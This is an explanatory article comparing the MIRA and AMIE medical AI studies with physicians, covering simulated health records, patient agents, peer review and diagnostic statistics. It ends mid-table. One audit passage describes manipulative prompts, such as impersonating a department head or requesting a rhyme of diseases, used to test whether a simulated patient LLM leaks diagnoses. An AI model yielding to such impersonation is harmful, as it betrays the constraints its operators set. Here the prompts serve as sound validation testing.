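# MIRA and AMIE: the two Nature studies of June 2026 that compared medical AI with doctors

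## The two papers and how medical AI is compared with doctors

MIRA and AMIE are research systems that use artificial intelligence to do parts of a doctor's work. *Nature* published a paper on each on 17 June 2026. MIRA, short for Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action, comes from the group of Jakob Kather, an oncologist and professor of clinical artificial intelligence in Dresden. The first author of the MIRA paper is the physician Dyke Ferber. AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, comes from Google Research and Google DeepMind. *Nature*'s citation for the AMIE paper lists Valentin Liévin and Anil Palepu first, while Google's page for it lists Khaled Saab and David Stutz first. Neither system treated a living patient in these studies.

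MIRA took histories, ordered tests and prescribed treatment in a simulated record system, using emergency cases that the Dresden team had rebuilt from real hospital records. Its average diagnostic accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 78.1% for a panel of six physicians, according to Nature Asia's press release on both papers, *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Saab, Stutz and colleagues, 2026) compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians (PCPs) on 100 written cases, each spanning several visits. PCPs are doctors who give general, first-contact care. Specialists rated AMIE's handling of the cases as non-inferior to the physicians' and rated its plans higher for precision and fit with clinical guidelines. In trial statistics, "non-inferior" ordinarily means not worse by more than a margin set in advance.

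### The systems and the work they attempt

Both systems run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to produce text. An agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a series of actions, choosing each one based on the result of the last. MIRA had eleven tools and more than 85,000 possible actions, including blood tests, scans, prescriptions and admissions, according to *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records*, a statement from Kather's research centre, EKFZ for Digital Health.

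Those actions take place in an electronic health record (EHR), the hospital software that stores patients' data and lets staff order tests and drugs. A recommendation in a chat window has no effect until somebody enters it in the EHR as an order. MIRA enters orders itself in a sealed-off copy of such a system, while AMIE talks with the patient and writes a plan. In a reaction collected by the Science Media Centre, one expert said that AMIE conducts a consultation like a doctor, whereas MIRA aims to work like one within a hospital.

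MIRA's task is the emergency department work-up, the steps from a patient's arrival to a working diagnosis and first treatment. *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Kather, 2026) gives a simplified example in its supplementary information. A patient has a cough, fever and shortness of breath. MIRA takes the patient's history, orders blood tests and a chest CT scan, and diagnoses pneumonia. It then admits the patient and prescribes the medicines the patient took at home, plus two antibiotics with exact doses.

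Most of that example is diagnosis, or naming the disease. Management comes next and means deciding on tests, treatment and follow-up over time, which can include deciding to wait. Schaekermann (2026), in *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health*, describes it as tracking symptoms across appointments, working through guidelines as they change and adjusting medicines. Management is harder to grade. A diagnosis usually has a right answer, but two good physicians with the same patient and information may choose different plans, as Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*. MIRA's headline figure is a score for diagnosis and AMIE's headline finding is a judgement about management, so comparing the two results can't show which system is better.

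A comparison with doctors also depends on which doctors take part. MIRA was first compared with four residents, who are doctors still training in a specialty, and two specialists. The journal's referees objected that this group could not represent experienced emergency physicians. The team replied, in the peer review file of *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), that Germany has no board certification (formal recognition of completed specialty training) in emergency medicine. Residents two to four years into training do most of the daily work in emergency departments there, overseen by certified internists, surgeons or anaesthetists. The team could therefore defend its group as typical of a German emergency department, but it also recruited four board-certified physicians from other specialties who had emergency experience.

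### Replaying real records

The Dresden team tested MIRA by replaying 574 cases from MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. The cases cover eight conditions, from appendicitis (148 cases) to pancreatic cancer (23).

A language model, the patient agent, plays the patient. It receives only the documented history of the present illness and is instructed not to invent anything or reveal any diagnosis that doctors reached later. When MIRA orders a test, the simulator returns the earliest result in the record, so that the case resembles a first, untreated visit. If the Boston hospital never ran the test, the simulator returns "N/A". In Kather's pneumonia example, MIRA requested many blood values. The simulator returned numbers for potassium, glucose and creatinine, but N/A for albumin, C-reactive protein and D-dimer. The physical examination works in a similar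 way: MIRA requests findings that the Boston doctors wrote down. The human physicians in the study questioned the same patient agent and used the same tools through a graphical interface.

This method has the advantage of using real illnesses in patients who often have other diseases and take many medicines, sometimes thirty or more. A team can run hundreds of cases, give the same ones to a machine and a physician, and repeat the test later with another system. Every order is a coded entry, so the researchers can count which tests each side requested as well as grade the final answer.

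The weakness is the fixed record. Kather describes the documented steps as one of many valid routes to a diagnosis. Some laboratory values in the database come from routine panels, and the choice of ultrasound over CT may have depended on which machine was free. Anyone who takes a different but sensible route gets "N/A" for any result that isn't in the record. A referee criticised this. The authors replied that letting a language model make up plausible results instead would require a model of each patient's physiology and drug effects, which is extremely hard to check. They added that real doctors also have to manage without a result when a laboratory machine is down.

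That defence is reasonable but incomplete, because a broken machine fails regardless of the patient, while an N/A in a replayed record does not occur at random. Whoever ordered the test can infer from an N/A that the treating team probably saw no need for it, and from a result that the team probably did. MIRA and the physicians had access to the same hints, so the problem probably affects their absolute scores more than the gap between them, unless one side was better at using the hints.

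Another referee worried that the patient agent might behave as a "perfect historian", clearer and more orderly than a frightened person in pain. The agent is built from a discharge summary, which doctors write after the fact as a coherent story. The authors replied that it sees only the history section and gives information only when asked. They also checked for leaked diagnoses. The referee accepted the checks but held that only a study with real patients could fully remove the limitation.

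Every patient in the main set had been ill enough for admission, so those cases cannot show whether MIRA recognises people who could safely go home. The team built 80 additional cases to test that. Reviewers also dropped 26 of 600 candidate cases because essential evidence, such as an outside X-ray, was missing from the database. At a referee's request, the team cautioned that MIMIC-IV may have been among the training data of MIRA's language model. They thought this unlikely, since researchers must register for access, but advised treating the scores as a possible upper bound.

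Replay can show whether a decision resembles what doctors did or what guidelines advise, but it cannot show what the decision would have led to, whichever cases are chosen. If MIRA withholds a drug that the Boston doctors gave, for example, the patient in the simulation gets neither better nor worse.

### Actors and written scenarios

Google's team used the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE), a format medical schools use to examine students. A clinician sees a patient actor, who is trained to play a patient from a written scenario, and examiners grade the encounter on set criteria. In the peer review file of *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2026), one referee called OSCEs a widely recognised standard for medical students and for licensing exams around the world, and said the AMIE paper was significant mainly for its good results on one.

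In the AMIE study, each actor played a scenario twice by typed chat, once with AMIE and once with a physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. Specialist physicians then graded the transcripts and care plans, also without knowing which came from AMIE.

An actor who has talked with the doctor can say afterwards whether the doctor was polite, explained things well or dealt with a worry. A replayed record cannot provide this feedback. The replayed emergency cases also end at admission, while a scenario's writer can add later visits with new symptoms, test results and responses to treatment, so a study can test management over time. However, the writers decided beforehand what would happen at later visits, so a poor plan at the first visit could not by itself make the patient sicker at the second.

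Palepu and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios are artificial. The cases have definitive answers because graders need them. They involve little of the searching through old records that occupies real doctors, and the mix of cases does not match that of any clinic. Visits set weeks apart in the scenarios took place only a day or two apart, which probably helped the human physicians because they had less time to forget. One referee called a sample case of pheochromocytoma, a rare tumour of the adrenal gland, "really contrived" because the disease seldom presents so plainly. If many of the scenarios are like that one, textbook knowledge would help more in the study than in practice.

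During MIRA's peer review, a referee urged the Dresden team to use actors, as Google had done. The team agreed that actors are the gold standard for testing how a clinician takes a history, but argued that using them would have limited the number of cases. They also doubted that actors solve the realism problem. The actors in Google's earlier work were medical students, residents and nurse practitioners, who may well describe symptoms more clearly than a patient would, and OSCEs deliberately reduce the variation of real encounters. The team called this a different "realism-to-control trade-off", which seems fair, since the worry about the perfect historian also applies to a trained actor with a script, though perhaps less strongly.

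In both studies the physicians worked under unfamiliar conditions. A referee of the MIRA paper said that its task suited an AI agent better than a human, because medicine is more than an EHR interface. In the AMIE study physicians consulted by live typed chat, whereas doctors who consult remotely usually use telephone or video. A lead over physicians in either study therefore applies only to that task under those restrictions. Neither study measured whether patients recover.

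### Earlier work by the two groups

AMIE first appeared in *Nature* as a system for diagnosis. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), published online on 9 April 2025, compared it with 20 primary care physicians on 159 scenarios from Canada, the United Kingdom and India. Each scenario was a single text-chat consultation with a patient actor. AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians'. Specialists rated AMIE higher than the physicians on 30 of 32 criteria, and the patient actors did so on 25 of 26.

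Tu and colleagues also tried to find out why AMIE did better than the physicians. They gave AMIE the transcripts of the physicians' consultations and asked it for diagnoses. These were about as accurate as the diagnoses from its own conversations, and more accurate than the physicians'. AMIE's advantage therefore came from interpreting what patients said, not from drawing more information out of them. Its high marks for empathy are harder to interpret, because its replies were longer and more structured and the raters may have mistaken length for empathy. Only ten of the scenarios mainly described patients with no new disease, whereas much of primary care consists of ruling disease out.

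Before MIRA, the Dresden group built an AI agent for cancer medicine. In *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025) connected the language model GPT-4 to software that detects genetic changes from images of tumour tissue, software that outlines structures on scans, and searches of the medical literature and a cancer gene database. On 20 realistic patient cases, the agent's decision-making accuracy was 87.2%, compared with 30.3% for GPT-4 without these tools. This very large difference comes from a very small set of cases. MIRA also connects a general language model to medical tools, but it uses those of a hospital record system instead of the oncology tools.

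### The route to publication

Google made its management study public long before *Nature* published it. *From diagnosis to treatment* (Liévin and Palepu, 2025), a blog post of 6 March 2025, reported 20 physicians. The preprint by Palepu and colleagues followed two days later and reported 21, as does the *Nature* paper. All three reported 100 scenarios.

Both papers spent more than a year in review, so they describe systems built on older models, all from 2024. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reported that AMIE runs on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and MIRA on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

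The MIRA manuscript went through three rounds of revision, and the system was called AIDOC in the first two versions. In the second round of reports, a referee pointed out that Aidoc is an established company selling AI for radiology, with products cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, and asked for a new name to avoid confusion. The authors renamed the system, but much of the published review file still refers to it as AIDOC.

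## How MIRA works inside a simulated health record

### One case from complaint to admission

The supplementary information of *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* contains enough of the pneumonia case to follow MIRA request by request. MIRA starts with only the chief complaint, the main symptom that brought the patient to hospital. It questions the patient agent in writing, one or two questions at a time. Its instructions are to begin with open questions and then cover earlier illnesses, family history, medicines, allergies and habits. This patient has a cough, a fever and shortness of breath.

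When the history is complete, MIRA calls a tool named Plan, which produces a list of next steps. MIRA then requests the physical examination, whose findings include weaker breath sounds on both sides. It orders a long list of blood tests. The white cell count is 13.6 thousand per microlitre, above the normal maximum of 10.0. The share of neutrophils, the white cells that usually multiply in a bacterial infection, is also high. Creatinine and urea nitrogen are slightly raised. Both are waste products that the kidneys clear, so a doctor would check them before setting the dose of many antibiotics.

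MIRA next orders a chest CT, with a note for the radiologist that summarizes the symptoms and breath sounds and asks about pneumonia. The simulator returns the report on the real patient's scan, so no radiologist reads the note. The report describes dense consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus instead of air) in the left upper lobe, with no abscess and no fluid around the lungs. It also lists calcified lymph nodes and a calcified granuloma, probably left over from an old infection. MIRA diagnoses pneumonia, prescribes the patient's home medicines and two antibiotics, and admits the patient.

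MIRA probably chose CT partly because of the instructions behind the Plan tool, in which the Dresden team asks for the test with the highest diagnostic accuracy and gives chest CT over chest X-ray as the example. MIRA's apparent clinical preference may therefore partly reflect the team's. An X-ray can also support a diagnosis of pneumonia, with less radiation and at lower cost.

### The model and its tools

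MIRA's language model is OpenAI's GPT-4o. On its own, GPT-4o only produces text, so the team gave it a list of tools, with the details each tool requires, and wrote software that runs whichever tool the model selects. EKFZ for Digital Health counts eleven tools, which the supplementary information describes as follows.

| Tool | What MIRA supplies | Range of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Patient History | A request for documents from earlier visits or other hospitals | Pancreatic cancer cases only |
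| Physical Examination | A request for the recorded findings | No menu |
| Blood | Names of blood values | 246 values |
| Urine | Names of urine values | 28 values |
| Microbiology | Names of cultures and other tests for germs | 176 tests |
| Imaging | Type of imaging, body region, note for the radiologist | 16 types, 19 regions |
| Procedure Search | A search phrase | 85,257 procedures, up to 10 results per search |
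| Procedure | The exact name of one search result | As above |
| Medication | Drug, dose, unit, interval, frequency, route | 33 routes, free choice of drug name |
| Plan | A request for the next steps | No menu |
| Admission | A short diagnosis | Free text |

The tool list also has a twelfth entry, CloseCase, which MIRA uses to choose between admission and discharge and to give its reasons. The ordinary Admission tool only lets MIRA name a diagnosis and admit the patient, so CloseCase is probably for the separate test of whether MIRA can recognise patients who may go home.

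The centre's figure of more than 85,000 possible actions comes almost entirely from the procedure catalogue. The blood, urine and microbiology tests and every pairing of imaging type with body region add up to 754. Much of the catalogue, such as pancreas transplants, is irrelevant to a first work-up of these eight conditions, so the figure overstates how many options MIRA has to consider in a typical case. The catalogue is still an obstacle, because MIRA has to find the right entry. It searches with a phrase, receives up to ten matches and orders one by its exact name. If none fits, it can search again or give up.

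Hospitals usually bundle common blood tests into panels that a doctor can order with one click. According to the *Peer Review File*, the team left these panels out, so both MIRA and the physicians had to select each value separately. Ticking forty boxes is tedious for a person, but a language model can list forty names at once, which may be one reason why MIRA ordered more blood tests than the physicians did.

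One referee thought the menus were among the most useful ideas in the study. A language model that can order only from a fixed list is less likely to hallucinate, or make something up, and the referee expected this to make medical use safer. The authors agreed and added that fixed menus also make orders easier to check. A menu stops MIRA from ordering a blood test that does not exist, but MIRA can still order the wrong test, and the tool list has no fixed menu of drug names.

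### The repeated plan

The team's instructions to GPT-4o open with "You are a medical superintelligence" and then set out the steps MIRA must follow. It must finish the history before it calls Plan, run the tests that Plan proposes, and call Plan again once the results are in. It must then order treatment, call Plan a last time, and carry out whatever is still missing before it closes the case. It must also explain each step to the patient.

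Plan has separate instructions. It works from the conversation and the results so far, and proposes only steps that MIRA has not yet taken. The steps come with conditions, such as using CT if ultrasound is unavailable, which is useful because the simulator often has no result for a test. Plan must also fill in every detail of an order. The team's example of a bad plan is a remark that intravenous antibiotics may help. Its example of a good plan is an order for ceftriaxone, 1 gram into a vein every 24 hours, with drug, dose, unit, interval and route in separate fields.

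MIRA has to follow the plan strictly, so much of the clinical judgement happens in the Plan step. The rest of the system mostly talks to the patient and places the orders. The wording of the Plan instructions suggests that a second language model does the planning. That would fit The Decoder's report that MIRA uses both GPT-4o and o1-preview, a model OpenAI built for longer reasoning.

The team also mapped the order in which MIRA used its tools. In a typical urinary tract infection, MIRA took the history, made a plan, requested the examination findings and revised the plan. It then ordered blood, urine and microbiology tests, added imaging where necessary, prescribed drugs, checked the plan again and admitted the patient. The team describes this as the routine sequence of hospital care, from less to more invasive steps, and reports that MIRA followed it for every diagnosis. This is good evidence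 that GPT-4o can follow a long procedure in order, but weaker evidence that it worked out a sensible order for itself, since the instructions already put history first, tests second and treatment third.

MIRA was limited to 20 conversational turns, while the physicians could continue for as long as they liked.

### From a tool call to an entry in the record

Hospitals buy their record systems from different vendors, so the systems need a common format to exchange data. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is the standard format. It sets a fixed structure for each kind of entry, such as a scan request, a prescription or a laboratory result.

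In the pneumonia case, GPT-4o selects the Blood tool and lists the values to retrieve. The tool turns the list into a FHIR request and sends it to a server inside the test environment. Standard medical codes identify each item, so "potassium" refers to the same test in every system. The server looks up the patient in the MIMIC-IV data and returns a FHIR observation, the standard entry for a result. GPT-4o receives it as plain lines of text, each with a name, a value, a unit and a normal range. Potassium, for example, is 4.2, with a normal range of 3.5 to 5.4. Imaging works the same way, except that the observation contains a written report.

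A referee called this use of FHIR a major strength because it offers a practical path to real hospital systems. A record system that accepts FHIR requests from other software could in principle accept them from MIRA. A hospital would need more than a compatible format, however. The authors suggest keeping every order pending until a physician has reviewed it, using a second agent to check prescriptions against official drug information, and adding a time lock to block duplicate orders. The system in the study had none of these safeguards.

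### What the simulator gives back

The simulator returns only the earliest result of each test, so neither MIRA nor the physicians could repeat a test to see whether a value had risen or fallen. Doctors often rely on such trends to tell whether a patient is getting worse.

One referee saw the "N/A" replies for tests that the Boston hospital never ran as part of a wider problem. The referee wrote that the environment was "static" and "sanitized" and left out the passage of time, scarce resources and ambiguous data. The authors replied that MIRA still has to work in stages, because it receives results only after requesting them, and that the server takes several seconds to process each request. The first point is fair, but the second is a weak answer, because a delay of seconds is little like an hour's wait for a scanner, during which a real patient's blood pressure may fall.

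MIRA also doesn't examine patients and can only request what the Boston doctors wrote down. An early version of the manuscript described MIRA as performing an examination, but the authors changed the wording after a referee objected. MIRA likewise reads the radiologist's report and never sees the scan. The authors point out that hospital doctors also depend on reports from radiologists and pathologists. This is true of scans, but an emergency physician normally examines the patient in person, and noticing weak breath sounds is part of making the diagnosis. In the pneumonia case, one Boston doctor had already heard the weak breath sounds and another had read the imaging, so MIRA had to request their findings and combine them.

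A referee who builds AI products asked why the team had simulated the conversation and the examination, since hospitals will need people for both for the foreseeable future. The team agreed about the near future, but said it had included these steps so that MIRA would have to gather information as a clinician does. Most tests of language models present all the facts at the start. The team's reason is a good one, because a system that receives a finished summary never has to decide what to ask.

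Pancreatic cancer needed an exception because many of these patients arrived with reports from other hospitals, such as a CT scan showing a mass in the pancreas. Some patients did not know what the reports contained, and the structured part of the database often lacked them. The team therefore used a language model to extract the earlier findings from the discharge letters, and gave MIRA the Patient History tool to read them. The extraction instructions exclude the current stay from the lists of outside scans and existing results, although separate fields cover a biopsy and major pancreatic surgery during that stay.

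### The patient agent

The team gives the patient agent the documented history, the main symptom and the list of home medicines. The agent must use lay language. It answers closed questions without adding anything, and open questions in one to three sentences without revealing everything at once.

The history can contain events from after the patient's arrival, such as a procedure in the emergency department. The model is instructed to ignore these events and never reveal them. Keeping what the patient knows separate from what doctors found out later therefore depends partly on the model following its instructions, so the team had to check for leaks.

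Two of the instructions make the simulated patient's answers tidier than a real patient's. One tells the patient agent to deny any symptom that the history does not mention. Doctors do not write down everything, and they are more likely to record what turned out to matter. If a real patient had a mild headache and the doctor left it out, the simulated patient will deny having one. This removes some of the misleading symptoms that a real patient might mention, and gives MIRA a clear "no" where a real patient might have said "maybe".

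Some records warn that the medication list may be inaccurate, but the patient agent must disregard the warning and treat the list as true. It can then recite every drug on the list, including 34 in one case, with doses where the record has them. Few people could do that in an emergency department. The MIRA paper cites a hospital study in which compiling the best possible medication history took a median of 24 minutes per patient.

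### The "perfect historian" and the audits

One referee feared that the simulated patient was a "perfect historian", more orderly than a real patient, and that this might inflate MIRA's performance. The same referee had earlier said that taking a history from a simulated patient means extracting information, while clinicians have to acquire it under uncertainty. Another referee accepted an artificial patient because it allowed testing at scale, but wanted proof that it did not leak diagnoses and gave the same answers when a question was reworded.

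The team ran several audits in response. It first reviewed all 933 conversations from the comparison with physicians, in which MIRA and two groups of doctors each worked through the same 311 cases. The patient agent did not disclose a diagnosis prematurely in any of them, so the true rate of such leaks is probably below 0.4%.

In 31 of the conversations (3.3%), the patient mentioned tests or examinations from before the visit. The researchers counted these disclosures separately, because a real patient may well know about a recent scan. They occurred in only three conditions: 14 of 63 conversations about pancreatic cancer, 11 of 135 about urinary tract infection and 6 of 135 about pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The distinction is sensible, but a patient who mentions a scan that showed a mass in the pancreas has nearly given away the diagnosis without naming it. These disclosures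 can hardly explain a lead for MIRA, since it received 8 of them, compared with 16 for the mixed-experience physicians and 7 for the board-certified ones.

The second audit tested how the patient agent responded to manipulation. The team wrote eleven manipulative prompts and tried each on 80 cases, ten per condition. The questioner poses as the head of department in one prompt and as a doctor worried about malpractice in another, and in a third asks for a rhyme containing every possible disease. None of the 880 replies leaked a diagnosis, but 119 disclosed earlier tests, and 97 of those came from the 110 replies in pancreatic cancer cases.

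For the third audit, the team had a language model reword 622 questions from the study's conversations. They gave each reworded question to a fresh copy of the patient agent, along with the same preceding conversation. A physician judged the original and new answers consistent in 618 pairs (99.4%), and a language model judged 98.9% of the same pairs consistent. Excluding replies with no medical content, the physician also found that 99.3% of the original answers and 99.1% of the new ones agreed with the documented history.

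The language model that scored the answers was instructed to count two as consistent if both could be true of the same patient, even if one was shorter or omitted a symptom that the other included. A pair would therefore pass even if only one wording of a question led the patient agent to mention pain that moved to the lower right of the belly, a typical sign of appendicitis that could decide the diagnosis. The comparison with the documented history is equally lenient, because the patient agent can deny any symptom that the history leaves out and still pass. The scores show that the patient agent rarely contradicts itself or its source, but not that every questioner gets the same information.

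The audits also do not answer the referee's objection that the simulated patient is a perfect historian. They would have exposed a patient who gave the answer away or made things up, but near-perfect consistency is what one would expect from a patient who gives too orderly a history. Real people misremember dates, change their story when a second doctor asks, and forget to mention the tablet they take at night.

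The team made one attempt to measure how orderly the simulated patient's account was. It divided the patient's side of 80 conversations into 1,344 utterances, each a single complete thought, and had a physician and a language model mark the ones that helped to establish the diagnosis. The share ranged from 22% in pneumonia to 43% in pancreatitis. All the useful information had come out by the middle of the conversation in appendicitis, but it kept coming until the end in pancreatitis, diverticulitis and pulmonary embolism. So the patient agent does not give a textbook description in its first reply. Without the same count for real emergency patients, though, nobody can say whether these shares are realistic. The team presents the analysis as exploratory.

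They also argued that there is no accepted measure of how coherent real patients are, and that doctors shape the histories they hear. They cited research in which emergency patients spoke for about 12 seconds on average before somebody interrupted, and only about a fifth finished their opening statement. This supports the simulation's question-and-answer format but is less relevant to the content of the answers, which in a real department may be confused or wrong however the doctor asks.

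Their best argument is that MIRA and the physicians faced the same patient agent, so an easy patient made the task easier for both. They added that both still made mistakes, especially in pneumonia and urinary tract infection, and that MIRA coped with patients the team had instructed to mislead it. Sharing a patient agent does make the comparison fairer, but an easy patient may still help MIRA more. Experienced doctors know how to get a usable history from a frightened or rambling person, and that skill matters little when every answer is clear. In Google's earlier study, AMIE's advantage over physicians came from interpreting what patients said, not from getting more information out of them. If MIRA is similar, a patient who answers clearly leaves it with interpretation, the part of the job it does best.

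### The clinician-run simulator and the realism survey

One referee proposed two ways to find out how much the simplifications matter. The first was a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, in which a clinician would play the part of the record system. The clinician could delay a result, declare a scanner unavailable or supply a plausible value for a test that the Boston hospital never ran, and the team could see how MIRA adapted.

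The authors called the suggestion excellent but declined it. They wanted a test that could run hundreds of cases and that others could repeat exactly, and said a live experiment would need its own protocol and amount to a separate study. Instead, they recruited more physicians and reviewed MIRA's orders by hand. Their reasons justify not running a live experiment on all 574 cases, but a trial on a few dozen would have taken much less work and dealt directly with the missing results. The authors had rejected invented results because a language model might get the physiology wrong, but an experienced clinician would be less likely to do so.

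The second proposal was to survey the physicians after they finished their cases. They would rate the realism of the dialogue, the tools and the flow of information, for instance from 1 to 10, and describe how the simulation differed most from their daily work. The authors replied that a survey after the fact would suffer from recall bias, since the physicians might misremember the sessions. They listed the missing survey among the study's limitations and planned one for future work. They also argued that the simulation had "strong implicit validation" because ten physicians had completed their cases.

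Neither reason is convincing. Recall bias is a real concern for the first six physicians, who had finished before the referee wrote. But the four board-certified physicians joined afterwards, in response to the same report that asked for the survey, so the team could have surveyed them as soon as they finished. Completing a task is also little evidence that it was realistic, since a pilot can complete a session in a flight simulator and still find it unrealistic.

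## MIRA against physicians at diagnosis

### How the team chose the cases

MIRA's diagnostic score is the share of cases in which it named the disease that the Boston hospital had recorded. According to the peer review file of *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents*, the Dresden team first searched MIMIC-IV automatically for patients whose records carried the diagnosis code for one of eight diseases. It then selected cases using both the emergency department's diagnosis and the discharge diagnosis. It used both because discharge codes can reflect billing priorities, the patient may have arrived with a different problem, and emergency diagnoses made before all the results are in are sometimes wrong.

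Physicians reviewed 600 of the candidates. They knew the recorded diagnosis and judged whether a clinician could have reached it from the first day's information. They also checked for the minimum evidence that guidelines require, such as a chest image for pneumonia or, for pancreatitis, a blood test for the pancreatic enzyme lipase. They dropped 26 cases that lacked this evidence: 15 of cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), 6 of pneumonia, 3 of urinary tract infection, and 1 each of pancreatitis and appendicitis. They excluded 4% of the cases reviewed overall, but 6 of the 35 pneumonia cases, where X-rays taken elsewhere were sometimes missing.

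The final set had 574 cases, all from patients admitted to the hospital: 148 of appendicitis, 129 of cholecystitis, 90 of pulmonary embolism, 54 of diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the wall of the colon), 52 of pancreatitis, 49 of urinary tract infection, 29 of pneumonia and 23 of pancreatic cancer.

Using both diagnoses makes the reference answer more reliable, but it excludes patients who were admitted under a completely different working diagnosis. The Boston emergency doctors were therefore broadly right in the remaining cases, so the study cannot show whether MIRA would catch the diseases that emergency doctors miss, where a second opinion would be most useful.

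### The physicians and their task

Physicians also worked 311 of the 574 cases. Their graphical interface showed the chief complaint, which was also all that MIRA had at the start. They typed questions to the patient agent in a chat window, picked tools from a menu, and filled in orders with tick boxes and text fields. Results appeared in the chat. To finish, they entered a diagnosis in the Admission tool and saved the case.

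Neither MIRA nor the physicians had a list of diseases to choose from. The team kept its code private during peer review, partly because the documentation named the eight diseases and newly recruited physicians might have read it. But physicians who work through dozens of cases may notice that the same few diseases recur. If the four board-certified physicians divided the 311 cases equally, each saw about 78, or roughly ten per disease. MIRA presumably started each case with no memory of the last one, so noticing the pattern would have helped only the physicians.

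A referee thought the task suited an AI agent better than a human. The team replied that it wanted to isolate the part of emergency work done in the record system, where clinicians spend much of their time. Even so, the doctors could not watch the patient walk in or press on the painful spot, as they normally would, whereas MIRA only ever works with text.

Three referees objected to the first comparison group, the mixed-experience cohort of four residents and two specialists. One noted that none of the six was board-certified in emergency medicine. Another wanted the abstract to claim only that the system had outperformed six physicians in a simulation, and a third called the group's qualifications "unknown or questionable". Germany has no board certification in emergency medicine, so the team recruited the board-certified cohort from other fields. These four specialists, who had 7 to 11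 years of experience, worked through the same 311 cases, and the team made their results the main comparison.

This addresses the complaint about seniority better than the one about specialty. The referee had asked for doctors board-certified in emergency medicine, which is a separate specialty in the United States, where the cases come from. Such doctors might have done better than German specialists from other fields, but there is no way to tell from the study by how much.

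Working on American cases may also have put the German doctors, but not MIRA, at a disadvantage. According to The Decoder, the authors acknowledge the difference between German and other emergency systems as a limitation. The physicians encountered American drug names and testing habits, and probably read the records in a second language. This should matter less for diagnosis than for prescribing, since appendicitis looks much the same in both countries.

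Each physician had a separate share of the cases, so only one doctor in each cohort saw any given patient. A referee suggested a panel, and the team replied that pooling several doctors' opinions on one patient is unrealistic in an emergency department. That is a fair description of practice, but with this design each cohort's score depends heavily on a few individuals.

### The paired comparison

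On the 311 shared cases, MIRA's accuracy was 87.8% and the board-certified cohort's was 78.1%. Since both sides worked the same patients, the team could compare them case by case with McNemar's test. The test uses only the cases that one side got right and the other got wrong, because the rest don't show which side is better.

The supplementary information of *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* gives the counts. MIRA alone was right in 48 cases, and the board-certified physician alone was right in 18. If the two sides were equally good, these 66 disagreements should split roughly evenly, like 66 tosses of a coin. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the one observed, in either direction:

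p = 2 × P(at least 48 heads in 66 tosses) ≈ 0.0003

That is about one chance in 3,500. The odds ratio here is 48 divided by 18, or 2.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.52 to 4.87. Against the mixed-experience cohort, the counts were 64 and 14, which gives an odds ratio of 4.57, with an interval from 2.54 to 8.83, and a p-value far below one in a million.

The counts and percentages together give the full picture for the board-certified cohort:

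| | Physician right | Physician wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRA right | 225 | 48 | 273 |
| MIRA wrong | 18 | 20 | 38 |
| Total | 243 | 68 | 311 |

MIRA led the board-certified cohort by 30 cases, or 9.6 percentage points. The 95% range is roughly 5 to 15 points, by a standard calculation from these counts. MIRA's lead was larger than the board-certified cohort's lead of about 20 cases over the mixed-experience cohort, which was mostly residents.

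The table also suggests that combining diagnoses from doctors and MIRA could reduce errors. The physician correctly diagnosed 18 of the 38 patients MIRA got wrong. If a doctor and MIRA worked separately and someone could always tell which of them was correct, only 20 of the 311 patients would be misdiagnosed. The real gain would be smaller, because nobody can always tell and a doctor who sees MIRA's answer first may accept it without question.

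McNemar's test treats the 311 cases as independent, but only four physicians gave the human answers. If they had equal shares of the cases, three physicians at 84% and one at 60% would also average 78%, and MIRA's lead over the first three would be small. The supplementary tables contain no scores for individual physicians. The p-value is strong evidence that MIRA did better than these four doctors on cases like these, but much weaker evidence that it would do better than specialists in general. A separate group of six doctors also did worse than MIRA, which adds some support, though four of them were still in training.

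### Whose score was 78.1%

Nature Asia's press release attributes the 78.1% to "a panel of six physicians". This is probably a mistake, because the only group of six was the mixed-experience cohort, and the paired counts do not match that cohort.

MIRA's 87.8% of 311 cases is 273 correct diagnoses. To get a cohort's total, one subtracts the cases that only MIRA got right and adds those that only the physicians got right:

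- Board-certified cohort (four physicians): 273 − 48 + 18 = 243, which is 78.1% of 311.
- Mixed-experience cohort (six physicians): 273 − 64 + 14 = 223, which is 71.7% of 311.

This is an inference from published counts, but The Decoder also reports that four experienced specialists scored 78.1%. It gives 71.1% for the mixed team, which would mean 221 correct diagnoses instead of 223. The difference of two diagnoses is unexplained but doesn't change the conclusion.

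The mix-up understates MIRA's lead. MIRA beat the experienced specialists by ten points and the group of six doctors, four of them residents, by sixteen. A reader who knows that the second group was mostly residents would wrongly conclude that MIRA beat it by only ten.

### Results by disease

The next table splits the disagreements by disease. In each pair, the first number is how many cases only MIRA got right, and the second is how many only the physicians got right.

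| Disease | Shared cases | MIRA and board-certified cohort | MIRA and mixed-experience cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 43 | 5 and 0 | 8 and 0 |
| Cholecystitis | 45 | 4 and 2 | 10 and 3 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 45 | 3 and 2 | 4 and 2 |
| Diverticulitis | 44 | 6 and 3 | 7 and 2 |
| Pancreatitis | 42 | 8 and 1 | 15 and 1 |
| Urinary tract infection | 45 | 11 and 4 | 8 and 1 |
| Pneumonia | 26 | 8 and 3 | 8 and 2 |
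| Pancreatic cancer | 21 | 3 and 3 | 4 and 3 |

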